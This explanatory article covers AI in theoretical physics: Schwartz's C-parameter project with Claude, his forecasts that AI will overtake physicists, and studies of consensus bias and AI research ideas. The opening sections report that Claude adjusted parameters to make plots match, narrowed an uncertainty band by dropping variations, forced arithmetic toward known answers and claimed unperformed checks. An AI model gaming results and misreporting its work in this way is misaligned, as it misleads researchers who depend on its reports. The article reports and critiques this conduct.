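He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match, without looking for the mistakes that caused the mismatch. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, Claude replied that it had only been masking the problem. He spent a couple of days asking for corrections, until Claude found no more errors.

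The plot with the uncertainty band was worse. Theorists estimate such a band by changing the energies at which they evaluate the hard, jet and soft functions, usually by a factor of two either way. An exact answer wouldn't depend on these choices, so how far the result moves indicates how much the missing terms matter. Schwartz had asked for all three variations. Claude judged the hard variations too large and dropped them, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot made the prediction look more precise than the calculation supported, with no sign that anything had been left out.

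Schwartz wrote that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The record shows that Claude altered the results, but it can't establish the motive. A more modest explanation is that Claude's training favoured plausible output, such as a smooth curve with a narrow band. The practical consequence for a supervisor is the same either way, and Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself. He pointed out that he would also have done so with a new student, though Claude, unlike a student, had given him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

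Some of the errors are visible in the December draft. To show that three partons reach at most C = 3/4, Claude multiplied 6 by 1/3 three times, which gives 2/9, and then wrote that 2/9 × 3 equals 3/4, when it equals 2/3. Claude had left out the denominator of its formula and forced the result to match the known answer.

A more technical example concerns the anomalous dimensions, which have to balance because the physical prediction can't depend on the energy at which a theorist combines the functions. From this condition, Claude worked out that the soft function's anomalous dimension should be 12C_F + 2β0, or about 31, where C_F and β0 are constants of QCD. The draft then presents a direct calculation that gives the same result and describes the agreement as a nontrivial check. In the January paper the value is 2(2C_F + C_A) ln 3, or about 12, where C_A is another constant, and again a direct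 calculation agrees. In the draft, Claude had added the hard and jet contributions when it should have taken the difference. Claude can't have honestly obtained the first value by direct calculation, because β0 depends on how many types of quark there are, and at this order the soft function involves only the emission of a single gluon.

Schwartz lists other cases. Claude asserted, without deriving it, that a soft gluon raises C in proportion to its energy alone, but the increase also depends on the square of how far the gluon points out of the plane. It simplified a formula in the code because similar formulas elsewhere were simpler. The draft was also full of repetitions, forgotten sections and guesses presented as derivations. Most of these were easy to fix once he pointed them out.

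### The wrong central formula

The most serious error was in the factorisation theorem, where Claude had taken the jet functions from a different problem and used them almost unchanged. Schwartz missed it at first because the formula looked natural.

The error is in the draft, where a jet of mass m raises C by (8/3) m²/Q² whichever way the jet splits. Claude got this result by putting jet masses into a formula that holds only for three massless particles. Because the result depended only on the jet's mass, the standard jet functions seemed to apply after rescaling, and according to the draft, they are the same as for other measures of shape.

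The geometry rules this out. If a jet splits within the plane of the other two, the debris is still flat, so C can't rise above 3/4 at all. Near the symmetric arrangement, C exceeds 3/4 by about (3/2)λ3, where λ3 measures the momentum that leaves the plane. For a jet that splits at an angle φ to the plane, λ3 is 3(m²/Q²) sin²φ, so the excess is

(9/2)(m²/Q²) sin²φ.

That is zero for a split within the plane and largest for one at right angles to it. A standard jet function contains no information about φ. The draft correctly stated that soft gluons emitted within the plane have no effect, but Claude hadn't applied the same reasoning to the jets.

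Schwartz took hours to confirm that this was the problem. He then told Claude, in a single prompt, that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so, corrected the factorisation theorem and recalculated what depended on it. The posted paper includes the angle in its definition of the new function, which it obtains by averaging the standard jet function over φ.

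Comparison with known results had not exposed the error, because the coefficients of ln²c and ln c in the December draft agree with those of Catani and Webber and with the simulation. The January paper has the same coefficients but derives them from different jet and soft functions. In the corrected version, the ln 3 terms from the new jet functions cancel those from the soft function. Schwartz had only partial checks, not an exact test like the recursion for the gluon amplitude, and a formula could pass some of them and still be wrong.

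He went through the others anyway. One check was whether the result stays the same when the arbitrary energies change, and another whether the resummed formula reduces to the ordinary expansion in the right limit. Claude hadn't known which checks to make, but it understood each from a brief description and carried it out in about five minutes. Schwartz thinks a student who didn't know how to do them might need two weeks for each. Every check revealed mistakes in the equations or the code.

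He also had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, for the soft function, after Claude had failed. Agreement among all three was a good sign but did not guarantee that they were right. Schwartz found several places where all three had missed terms, and none could correctly handle a standard procedure for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result. Getting the physics right took about a week.

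### The posted paper

Schwartz's preprint came out on arXiv on 5 January 2026. Claude is no longer a co-author, because arXiv doesn't allow AI co-authors. The title page lists Claude as an AI research assistant, and the statement of contributions credits it with all the calculations, simulations, figures and manuscript preparation. Schwartz takes full responsibility for the content and thanks GPT-5.2 and Gemini in the acknowledgements.

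The final plot looks much like the one Claude had altered, but its uncertainty band is real. The band includes the hard variations, from half to twice the collision energy, and changes to three other settings, in up to 495 combinations. The uncertainty is 15–20% for C between 0.75 and 0.85. A small jump, well within the band, remains at C = 3/4 because some of the higher-order pieces on either side don't match exactly.

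Some slips survived as well. In the version dated 7 January, the eighth equation gives C as a sum over pairs of particles:

C = (3/2) × Σ |**p**_i||**p**_j| sin²θ_ij / (Σ|**p**|)²

The sum counts each pair once, so the factor in front of it should be 3. The factor 3/2 is for a sum that counts each pair twice. For three equal particles 120° apart, each of the three pairs contributes 3/4, so the sum is 9/4. Dividing by 3² gives 1/4, and multiplying by 3/2 gives C = 3/8, half the correct value. The December draft contains the same mistake, but it has no effect because the later derivation uses 3.

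The paper makes another factor-of-two error when it derives the logarithms above the edge. Putting its expansion of R(c) into its formula for the distribution gives a coefficient of 34/3 for ln²c, but the next line has 17/3. Catani and Webber found 17/3, and the simulation supports it, so the conclusion is right although the printed steps don't lead to it. It is a little surprising that such a simple error remained after 110 drafts and checks by three models and an expert.

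None of this undermines the paper's main result. Schwartz calls it a valuable contribution, mainly because new factorisation theorems are rare. He says that other physicists are using it and that a follow-up project will compare the prediction with data. Although he is judging his own work, he is an authority on the subject. In *The final few feet*, a post on his blog about computing and science, Karthik Duraisamy reported that colleagues in physics had confirmed that this was not a toy demonstration. He thought people were paying too little attention to how Schwartz had worked. Schwartz had used his expertise to direct one model closely and had spent hours verifying the last part, rather than relying on an elaborate system of autonomous agents.

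### Strengths, weaknesses and time

Schwartz found Claude good at routine algebra and calculus, writing code in several languages, fitting curves and combining results from many papers, though he advises checking the references one by one. It also revised its work as many times as he asked. Many of its weaknesses had partial remedies.

| Weakness | What Schwartz did about it |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have verified things it had not checked | Asked for line-by-line checks; put a standing order in its instructions to show each calculation or write "I don't know" |
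| Stopped looking after finding one error | Repeated "check again" until nothing new came up |
| Lost direction in long tasks | Gave it small steps and had it keep summaries in files |
| Went back to textbook conventions | Made it write down the paper's conventions, which wasn't enough |
| Gave the answer he seemed to want when he pressed it | Named no remedy |
| Made plots that were hard to read | Specified labels, fonts and colours one at a time |

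The standing order banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" because Claude used them to skip steps. Schwartz says such instructions helped only a little. Nearly all the remedies also depend on a supervisor who can tell when a check is incomplete. Anyone can usefully tell Claude to "check again", but a supervisor had to know the old jet function was wrong to ask for a new one.

By Schwartz's count, the project took 270 sessions, 51,248 messages and about 36 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The simulations used about 40 hours of processor time. He estimates that he spent 50 to 60 hours supervising. To write all the messages himself in that time, he would have had to type about 15 a minute, so most of them must have been the agent's own steps.

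He estimated that the same project would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a second-year student. With Claude it took two weeks. "Ultimately, it accelerated my own research tenfold," he wrote. The two weeks are documented, but the other figures are his guesses, since nobody did the project without AI or with a student.

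## March 2026: the forecast that AI will overtake physicists

Schwartz made his forecast in a three-hour session of invited talks called "Navigating the AI Revolution: Future-Proofing Your Science Career". The programme entry, APS's *Navigating the AI Revolution*, lists Schram, Egan, Schwartz and Ginsberg, in that order, followed by a panel discussion. The early-career audience had come for practical advice, but Chua found the session much more philosophical.

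The session began with specialised tools. In the abstract for *From Narrow AI to Autonomous Systems*, Schram credits "narrow" AI, which does one job, with improvements in predicting faults and analysing uncertain data. He calls autonomous systems the next logical step, with agents that would read the literature, propose hypotheses, control the instruments and adjust an experiment as results came in.

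Egan's talk was about her career. *From Physics Research to AI Impact* recounts that she studied the plasma around planets before moving to an energy laboratory. There she worked on automated laboratories, the energy use of data centres, and surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. She told APS News that a couple of years earlier, researchers commonly worked hard on a model for one type of spectrum, while general models could now often interpret such data with few or no examples. She also said that AI needs rapid feedback and huge amounts of data to learn from its mistakes, but complex experiments provide little of either.

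Ginsberg spoke last, on AI's likely path over the next decade, according to the abstract by Ginsberg, in *Beyond the Hype*.

### The argument

Schwartz had been giving versions of his talk, "10,000 Einsteins", since August 2024, when he presented it at a workshop in Boston and as a public lecture in Colorado. (A note under the lecture's announcement, Aspen Center for Physics' *10,000 Einsteins*, discloses that AI "enhanced" the abstract.) The Denver abstract, by Schwartz, in *10,000 Einsteins*, is cautious. It compares language models to strong undergraduates and, in many ways, to capable graduate researchers, and concludes that the role of human scientists will have to evolve. The talk itself went much further:

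1. Language models grow about tenfold a year, while people "are not growing much smarter".
2. People are the smartest things to have evolved on Earth so far, but they are "not the endpoint of intelligence".
3. Some problems in physics, perhaps including a theory of everything, may be beyond human understanding, as chess is beyond cats.
4. The models will surpass human intelligence within five years.
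5. Physicists who work with AI could give the world "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one Einstein".

Most of the reasoning is in his earlier writing and in the slides from 2024.

### Size as a measure of intelligence

Schwartz measured the growth of AI by the number of parameters, the numbers that training changes. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b. A neural network layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million, one for each connection, and usually another 1,000 that shift the outputs.

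The comparison with brains goes back to a two-page essay, *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (Schwartz, 2022), which compares a model's parameters to a brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Schwartz writes that a human brain has about 100 trillion synapses and a cat's about 10 trillion. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, while the best models a few years earlier had about 100 million, so he estimated that models were growing roughly tenfold per year. By 2024 he thought machines had caught up. The workshop slides, *10,000 Einsteins* (Schwartz, 2024), list GPT-4 as having "170 trillion (?)" parameters, slightly more than the 150 trillion synapses he now estimated for a human brain.

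| Model | Year | Parameters | Average growth per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | about 100 million | |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 15-fold |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 117-fold |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 1.8-fold |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | "170 trillion (?)" | 315-fold |

Model size grew close to tenfold a year on average from BERT to PaLM, but nearly all the growth came before 2021. Only GPT-4 returns to the trend, and OpenAI did not publish its size, which Schwartz himself marked with a question mark. If models had kept growing tenfold a year after PaLM, one released in March 2026 would have had about 5,400 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a single copy would fill the memory of tens of thousands of the most advanced AI chips.

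Size is also a poor guide to ability, as one of Schwartz's own examples shows. *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (Schwartz, 2021) compares two neural networks that recognise top quarks by their debris, a highly engineered one with 1.5 million parameters and another with only 34,000. The smaller network did about as well because its designers had arranged the particles in a tree that resembles the way they are produced.

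Anna Golubeva, who knew Schwartz through the AI institute they both belonged to, raised the problem soon after his 2022 essay came out. In *On interpretability in AI* (Golubeva, 2022), she doubts that parameters and synapses are comparable units, since artificial neurons only loosely resemble biological ones. She also points out that a model's abilities depend on the quantity and quality of its training data. Schwartz had conceded in the essay that "size isn't everything". By his figures, training PaLM took about a million kilowatt-hours, while a person needs about 10,000 over 16 years to learn to solve the same problems.

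The 2024 slides contain a second comparison, of computing work, which has an arithmetic error. Schwartz assumes the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and gives its total over 100 years as 10²². He compares this with 10²⁵ operations for training a language model, a thousand times as many. But 100 years is about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the brain's total should be about 3 × 10²⁵, three times the model's figure.

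Physics has advanced enormously over recorded history through better instruments, mathematics and teaching, even though human brains have hardly changed. One reader of a blog post by the physicist Douglas Natelson wrote in a comment that a second-year student today can tackle problems that would have defeated one a hundred years ago. Comparing AI with biological evolution leaves out this kind of progress, and AI is itself one of the tools that add to it.

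### Better measures

Tests of what models can do are more informative, but a single benchmark, or fixed set of test problems, stops being useful once the best models solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, described in its *Epoch impact report 2025*. GPT-4 scored 122 in March 2023. The highest score since then is 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

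The index has risen linearly since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best models gained 14 points a year after that date, against 6 for models without this ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the acceleration roughly coincided with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Parameter counts don't reflect such a change in training.

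A straight line on Epoch's index doesn't refute Schwartz's claim of exponential growth, because the index's points have no natural unit. The line also can't show when models will overtake people, because Epoch sets the scale using the scores of two AI models.

METR, another research group, uses a scale that does involve people. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* takes the logarithm of the horizon and gets a roughly straight line, which means the horizon has grown exponentially. METR originally estimated that it doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Globaia gives a more recent doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. That is close to Schwartz's tenfold, though it describes growth in task length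 rather than model size.

Schwartz estimates that the C-parameter calculation would have taken him about four months without AI, or some 85 working days. The horizon of a model that can do one-day tasks would have to double 6.4 times to reach that length, which would take a little over two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one, both within his five years. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that the trend continues and holds for theoretical physics as it does for software. A model at that horizon would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. Even so, Schwartz's forecast looks more reasonable on METR's measure than on his own.

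Another anonymous commenter on Natelson's *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), who had heard the talk, expected progress to stop once trainers could no longer outsmart the models. That doesn't follow if the model can learn from results. Schwartz's slides give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It didn't need a better player to teach it because the rules of chess determine who has won. Some results in theoretical physics can be checked in a similar way. For example, anyone can test the gluon formula with a recursion. But no rule determines whether an approximation is appropriate or a question is worth asking, and an experiment may take years to produce a result. Egan's point about slow feedback is therefore a stronger objection to the five-year forecast than the commenter's.

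### Cats and chess

Few physicists would dispute that something could be more intelligent than a human. Schwartz argued that machines have an advantage in physics because they lack two human limits. People can keep only five to nine concepts in mind at once, and they picture things in two or three dimensions because they have eyes, which, as he noted in 2024, "have nothing to do with particle physics".

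Particle physics already has small examples of machines finding something that people cannot explain. In his 2021 review, Schwartz describes programs that pick out bottom quarks from other quarks. When set to keep half the bottom quarks, an older method based on features that physicists understood let through one in 1,000 of the others. A neural network that worked from the particle tracks let through as few as one in 2,000. The network evidently used extra information in the data, but nobody had found a simple description of it.

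That is still far from a theory of everything that no person can understand, which Schwartz didn't consider the most likely outcome in 2021. He considered three possibilities. Physicists might find ordinary explanations for what the networks do, the explanations might be beyond human intelligence, or people might develop new concepts and a new language for them. He called the last "the most promising" and saw "no limit to our capacity to compartmentalize, simplify, and extrapolate". His example was the logarithm, which looks strange at first and becomes familiar with use.

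The 2022 essay is more pessimistic. In it, he argues that symmetry and good notation are aids for human minds, and that machines may have more powerful concepts which people will never grasp. He doesn't say what changed his mind. The comparison with cats also leaves out the ability he had emphasised a year earlier. Cats can't write anything down or build on what earlier cats worked out, while people have learned quantum mechanics without having evolved for it. Golubeva made the practical objection that people build these systems, so they can try to build ones that explain their results.

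Some problems may also be hard for any mind. Another commenter on Natelson's blog gave the example of a lattice with one electron for every three sites. Twelve electrons on 36 sites can be arranged in about 1.25 billion ways, and 27 electrons on 81 sites in about 2 × 10²¹. An exact description of the larger system needs a number for nearly every arrangement, and symmetries don't reduce the total enough for any conventional computer to store it. A more intelligent machine might find a better approximation, as physicists often do, but it couldn't do the exact calculation by brute force.

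Schwartz also considered what physicists would have left if he were right. In his example, a machine could calculate the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and which physicists can only measure, but nobody could follow the theory behind it. The machine could give people a simplified account, as popular science books do now. "Is this what we want? No," he wrote in the slides, adding that it might be the best available. At a Harvard panel in April 2026, the moderator imagined an AI that understood quantum gravity but found people not smart enough to explain it to. Schwartz replied that this would happen "sooner rather than later", according to Pattison (2026) in *The 'atomic bomb' of AI-driven science*.

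### The dates

Schwartz has given several dates for the overtaking, and they don't all refer to the same thing.

| Forecast made | What he expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Models reach the size of the human brain, then pass it | By 2030 |
| August 2024 | Machine and human intelligence are comparable | Already |
| March 2026, in Denver | Models surpass human intelligence | By about 2031 |
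| March 2026, in his essay for Anthropic | Models reach doctoral or postdoctoral level | About March 2027 |
| March 2026, in the same essay | AI outperforms people in every domain | About 2036 |

The 2024 entry is the best evidence against using size as a measure. Even if machines had matched the human brain in size by then, they were still weak at physics. On the scale of graduate study that Schwartz later used, they didn't reach the level of a student finishing the first year until August 2025.

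He made the five-year and ten-year forecasts within days of each other. They are compatible if "surpass human intelligence" means general reasoning and "every domain" includes manual laboratory work, which he expects people to keep doing for the foreseeable future. But he named no test for either forecast, so it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

The forecast for March 2027 is more useful because it is soon and relatively specific. Schwartz called it a "blunt extrapolation" and didn't show the calculation, but it might be based on his dates for the earlier levels. The models took four months, from August to December 2025, to advance from first-year to second-year level. At that rate, they would advance almost four more levels in the 15 months to March 2027, which would bring them close to the end of a six-year doctorate.

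The forecast extrapolates from two points, both his own judgements. It also treats the levels as equal steps, although he says that graduate school problems become open-ended after the second year. He admitted that he didn't know how the models would get there. Kagan-Kans has since reported that by autumn 2026 GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of a set of unpublished research problems, each about a day's work for a leading theorist. The models were therefore on or ahead of schedule in calculation, but physicists had chosen and stated those problems.

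Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, had made a more aggressive forecast than Schwartz. He told Quanta Magazine that within about three years AI could be writing papers as good as those of Edward Witten or Nima Arkani-Hamed, who are among the best-known living theorists. (Kaplan was once Arkani-Hamed's student.) A February blog post, *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* (2026), accepted the technical claim for the sake of argument but said that whether such papers would replace theorists depends on society. Schwartz's forecast has the same gap, since it predicts when models will surpass physicists but not when universities will stop employing them.

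### What 10,000 Einsteins would require

The talk's title refers to a bell curve of talent among physicists, with Einstein at the far right. Schwartz argued that AI can shift the whole curve to the right, so that many more people surpass Einstein.

Suppose, for illustration, that one physicist in 100,000 is an Einstein. On a normal curve, someone that rare is 4.26 standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) above the average. For one physicist in ten to reach the same level, that level would have to be only 1.28 standard deviations above the new average, so AI would have to raise everyone by about three standard deviations.

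| Shift of the curve, in standard deviations | Einsteins among 100,000 physicists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | about 55 |
| 2 | about 1,200 |
| 3 | about 10,000 |

The arithmetic partly supports Schwartz, because even a modest shift in a bell curve greatly changes how many people are at its extreme end. But three standard deviations is a large shift, which would raise an average physicist to a level that only about one in 740 reaches now. Nobody has measured talent in physics on such a scale, or knows whether it follows a bell curve that far out.

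As evidence that AI can do something like this, Schwartz's 2024 slides cite a Harvard Business School study of management consultants, in which AI improved the performance of the weaker half by 43% and the stronger half by 17%. Schwartz called AI a "skill-leveler" and asked whether it could do the same for high-energy theory.

But levelling differs from the change he needs, because it helps the weakest most. This narrows the curve and leaves fewer people far above the average. In the example, a shift of two standard deviations produces about 1,200 Einsteins if the spread stays the same, but only about 230 if the spread also shrinks by a fifth. Consultants who catch up with their best colleagues also remain within the range of existing consultants. The study is good evidence that AI can help a struggling researcher, but little evidence that it can create exceptional ones.

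The claim is also hard to reconcile with the five-year forecast. If AI surpasses people by 2031, physicists with AI assistants won't be the leading researchers for most of the century. In the slides, Schwartz treats AI-assisted physicists as a short-term stage, after which machines will propose problems as well as solve them.

A shortage of talent may not be what holds physics back. Schwartz suggested in 2024 that high-energy theory may have stalled because its problems are too hard for people, but a shortage of measurements would explain it just as well. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012, after CERN had built a powerful enough accelerator. Thousands of Einsteins might have suggested more alternatives in the meantime, but they couldn't have determined which was right. In his 2021 review, Schwartz wrote that only one of the many self-consistent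 theories describes nature, "and so experiments are essential".

More talent would help most where the obstacle is a calculation or an idea. Calculating the gluon amplitude required no new data, and neither does working out what remains when a black hole evaporates, although testing the answer would. Douglas Finkbeiner, a Harvard astronomer on leave at Anthropic, told the April panel that each answer raises three more questions and that science might need "more people, not fewer". If he is right, physics would have enough work for many Einsteins, but they would have to share a limited number of telescopes and accelerators.

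Schwartz's view of which skill is scarce makes his bell curve harder to interpret. "Once you specify the problem clearly, the solution will be almost automatic," he said in Denver, according to APS News. He called choosing the problem the fundamental thing that people can do and AI hasn't yet mastered. Einstein was exceptional at this. An assistant that makes every physicist better at calculation would improve a skill that Schwartz expects to become abundant, but it might leave them no closer to Einstein at choosing problems, the skill he expects to matter.

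## March 2026: the reply that good questions come from people

Ginsberg, who spoke right after Schwartz, agreed that asking the right question is the heart of physics, but he was more hopeful about what that means for physicists. He writes in his abstract that Roger Penrose and Kip Thorne trained him as a theoretical physicist and that he has since worked on AI for more than 40 years. He also wrote Dr. Fill, a program that won a crossword tournament in 2021. The radio programme Science Friday interviewed him about it and noted that Dr. Fill made three mistakes, while some people solved every puzzle perfectly, and that it can go wrong on any type of puzzle it has never seen. Ginsberg expressed his doubts about language models in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

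He replied that language models "generate the consensus response to hard questions" (the answer that most existing writing would support), while physicists do their best work when they depart from the consensus. He also said that asking questions is "at least so far, 100% our domain". Either claim could be true without the other. A model might find an unpopular answer to somebody else's question, or it might ask questions of its own but only conventional questions.

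Reports of the talk differ on how strong the claim about consensus was. Chua quotes Ginsberg as saying that AI "is incapable of" giving anything other than the consensus answer. APS News quotes Ginsberg as saying that models "currently are completely incapable" of it. The version with "currently" is easier to defend, because the models' tendency towards consensus comes from their training, which developers can change.

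### Where the consensus comes from

Suppose nine out of ten texts on a question give answer A and one gives answer B. The first training step uses a logarithmic penalty, which averages 0.33 for a model that gives A a probability of 90%. Raising that probability to 99% increases the average to 0.47, because the penalty on each text with answer B rises to 4.6. The penalty is therefore lowest for a model that favours the consensus only as much as the texts do, giving answer B one time in ten.

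Most of the narrowing comes from the second step, tuning on human preferences. According to *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), models learn the variety of their training text in the first step and can lose it in the second, because tuning maximises a score. The usual method in effect multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score, a prediction of how much people would like it, and β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1 and A scores just 0.3 higher than B, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, from 9:1 to about 180:1.

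Raters probably do give familiar answers higher scores. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to prefer text to which an untuned model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. But the narrowing isn't inevitable. The same paper shows that a model's output can also vary more than the text it is meant to imitate, depending on the model and the data.

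*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on example answers preserved variety, while tuning on preferences reduced it. After the preference tuning, all of a model's answers meant the same thing for 40 to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. That isn't necessarily bad, since the test asks factual questions and a model should answer those correctly every time. Janelle Shane, a laser scientist who also writes humour about AI, told APS News that she finds modern models more coherent than the neural networks she played with ten years ago, but "less of a blank slate and more of a sticker book".

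Sameness is a bigger problem when a request has many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

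*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that these numbers exaggerate the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a style, so even a river metaphor and a thief metaphor typically score about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains to be explained. In a new test of 15 more recent models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time mentioned a river.

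Nobody knows how many people would have chosen the river, which has been a metaphor for time since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and his co-authors started a small pilot to find out, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models. They also reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

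The third step of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, can work against the consensus. If B is the right answer and the model gives it once in 180 tries, training rewards that try and makes the steps that led to it more likely, no matter how many texts support A. The method fails only if the model never gives B, because then there is nothing to reinforce.

On the gluon amplitude, a model departed from the textbook answer, although three physicists had already suspected that answer was wrong. Later in 2026, a model disagreed with the human answers to research problems and was right. Ginsberg's first claim is therefore false as a general limit on language models, but it describes a real tendency when nobody can check the answer, as with many of the hardest questions in physics.

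Simona Mei of Université Paris Cité fears that AI's tendency to favour consensus could weaken people's critical thinking and originality. She told APS News that solving a problem sometimes depends on information that is "not repeated many times" but happens to be the relevant piece. Mei uses AI in her own work on galaxies, and at the summit she presented results in which it had cut contamination from image artefacts by 70%. Those programs perform a narrow image-analysis task, so the popularity of an opinion doesn't affect them.

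### Research ideas from machines

Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light has run some of the most direct tests of Ginsberg's second claim. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes a system that suggested projects to individual scientists, using a language model and a map of the concepts in 58 million papers. More than 100 research group leaders, in fields from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated how interesting over 4,400 of the suggestions were. Suggestions based on pairs of concepts from the map did no better than those GPT produced from paper titles alone.

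An interesting suggestion may still be impossible to carry out, so Arlt, Gu and Krenn built AI-Mandel, which also designs the experiment (*Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, 2025). They gave it no specific question, only the goal of finding interesting ideas in quantum physics.

1. A language model reads three random abstracts and a pair of concepts that nobody has combined yet but that a forecasting program considers promising. It proposes an idea that combines the two.
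2. A second instance of the model rejects ideas that aren't new, and a third rejects those that aren't feasible. Both give reasons, and the first one tries again.
3. Another instance translates each surviving idea into instructions for PyTheus, a program that designs experiments with light. If PyTheus returns an error, the model revises the instructions.

The system produced 187 ideas, and PyTheus found a design for 184 of them. The researchers went through the designs, picked the seven they found most interesting, and developed two into papers of their own. They believe many of the others could become papers or student projects.

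One of the two papers began with a way to exchange the states of two distant qubits (the basic units of quantum information) without first sharing entanglement between them. When the researchers analysed the design, they noticed by accident that part of it was a form of quantum teleportation that apparently no one had described before. AI-Mandel had invented it without recognising it. Arlt and his co-authors suspect that an artificial scientist may need something like curiosity or a desire for surprise, which AI-Mandel lacks.

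This shows that asking questions was no longer entirely human work by the time Ginsberg spoke. AI-Mandel used o4-mini, a small model that was already old by then. But people had decided that it should combine concepts, and they found the seven good ideas among the 184. GPT-5 also came up with the central idea of Hsu's paper, after Hsu had pointed it in the right direction, but the idea was a test for the wrong property.

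MacMillan, the Stanford doctoral student, told APS News that chatbots' flattery makes them hard to rely on for establishing what a field has already done. AI-Mandel addresses this with a separate novelty check. A model instructed to reject unoriginal ideas should be less prone to flattery, but it can still miss things, as the unnoticed teleportation scheme shows.

The models may tend to combine two existing things even when nobody asks them to. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from machine-learning conferences and from Nature Communications, which covers physics among other sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Nine models then each proposed an idea after reading the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

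| | Human papers | The nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Main motivation is to connect separate bodies of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to merge or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The human ideas were more often about explaining something, measuring it or finding out where a method fails. Individual ideas from the best models looked fine. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identifies the obstacle it is meant to remove, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers 2.56. The narrowness was visible only across thousands of ideas. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because the human ideas had survived months of work and peer review while the models' were first attempts. A model also seems likely to look for connections when given a short stack of papers. Even so, a gap that large and consistent across nine models is good evidence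 of a bias.

### Before and after the work

The best evidence on whether AI ideas are any good comes from research on language models, where a project can take weeks instead of years. In an earlier study, experts rated AI ideas higher than human researchers' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether that advantage would last once the ideas were carried out. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea without revealing whether it came from a person or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the resulting papers.

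| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is the study's firmest result. The human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, since there were only 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, and nobody has repeated the experiment in physics.

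*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a much larger sample. It gave six models access to the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with papers researchers in those fields published from January to August 2026. A language model summarised each proposal and paper under five headings: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. The score is the share of the human papers' headings that at least one similar proposal matched, with more weight for headings on which papers rarely agree.

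Researchers seldom have the same idea, so the 2026 papers matched each other at only 11 to 14% on this measure. The proposals averaged 18% of that human level, or a match of about 2%. They did somewhat better at citing the same earlier work, reaching 26% of the human level. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't come close to closing the gap.

A low match could mean that the models had found good directions the community had overlooked, which is what Ginsberg wants from a physicist. To check, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals and papers without knowing which was which. The experts rated the proposals that resembled no human paper lowest of all, so these were mostly weaker ideas.

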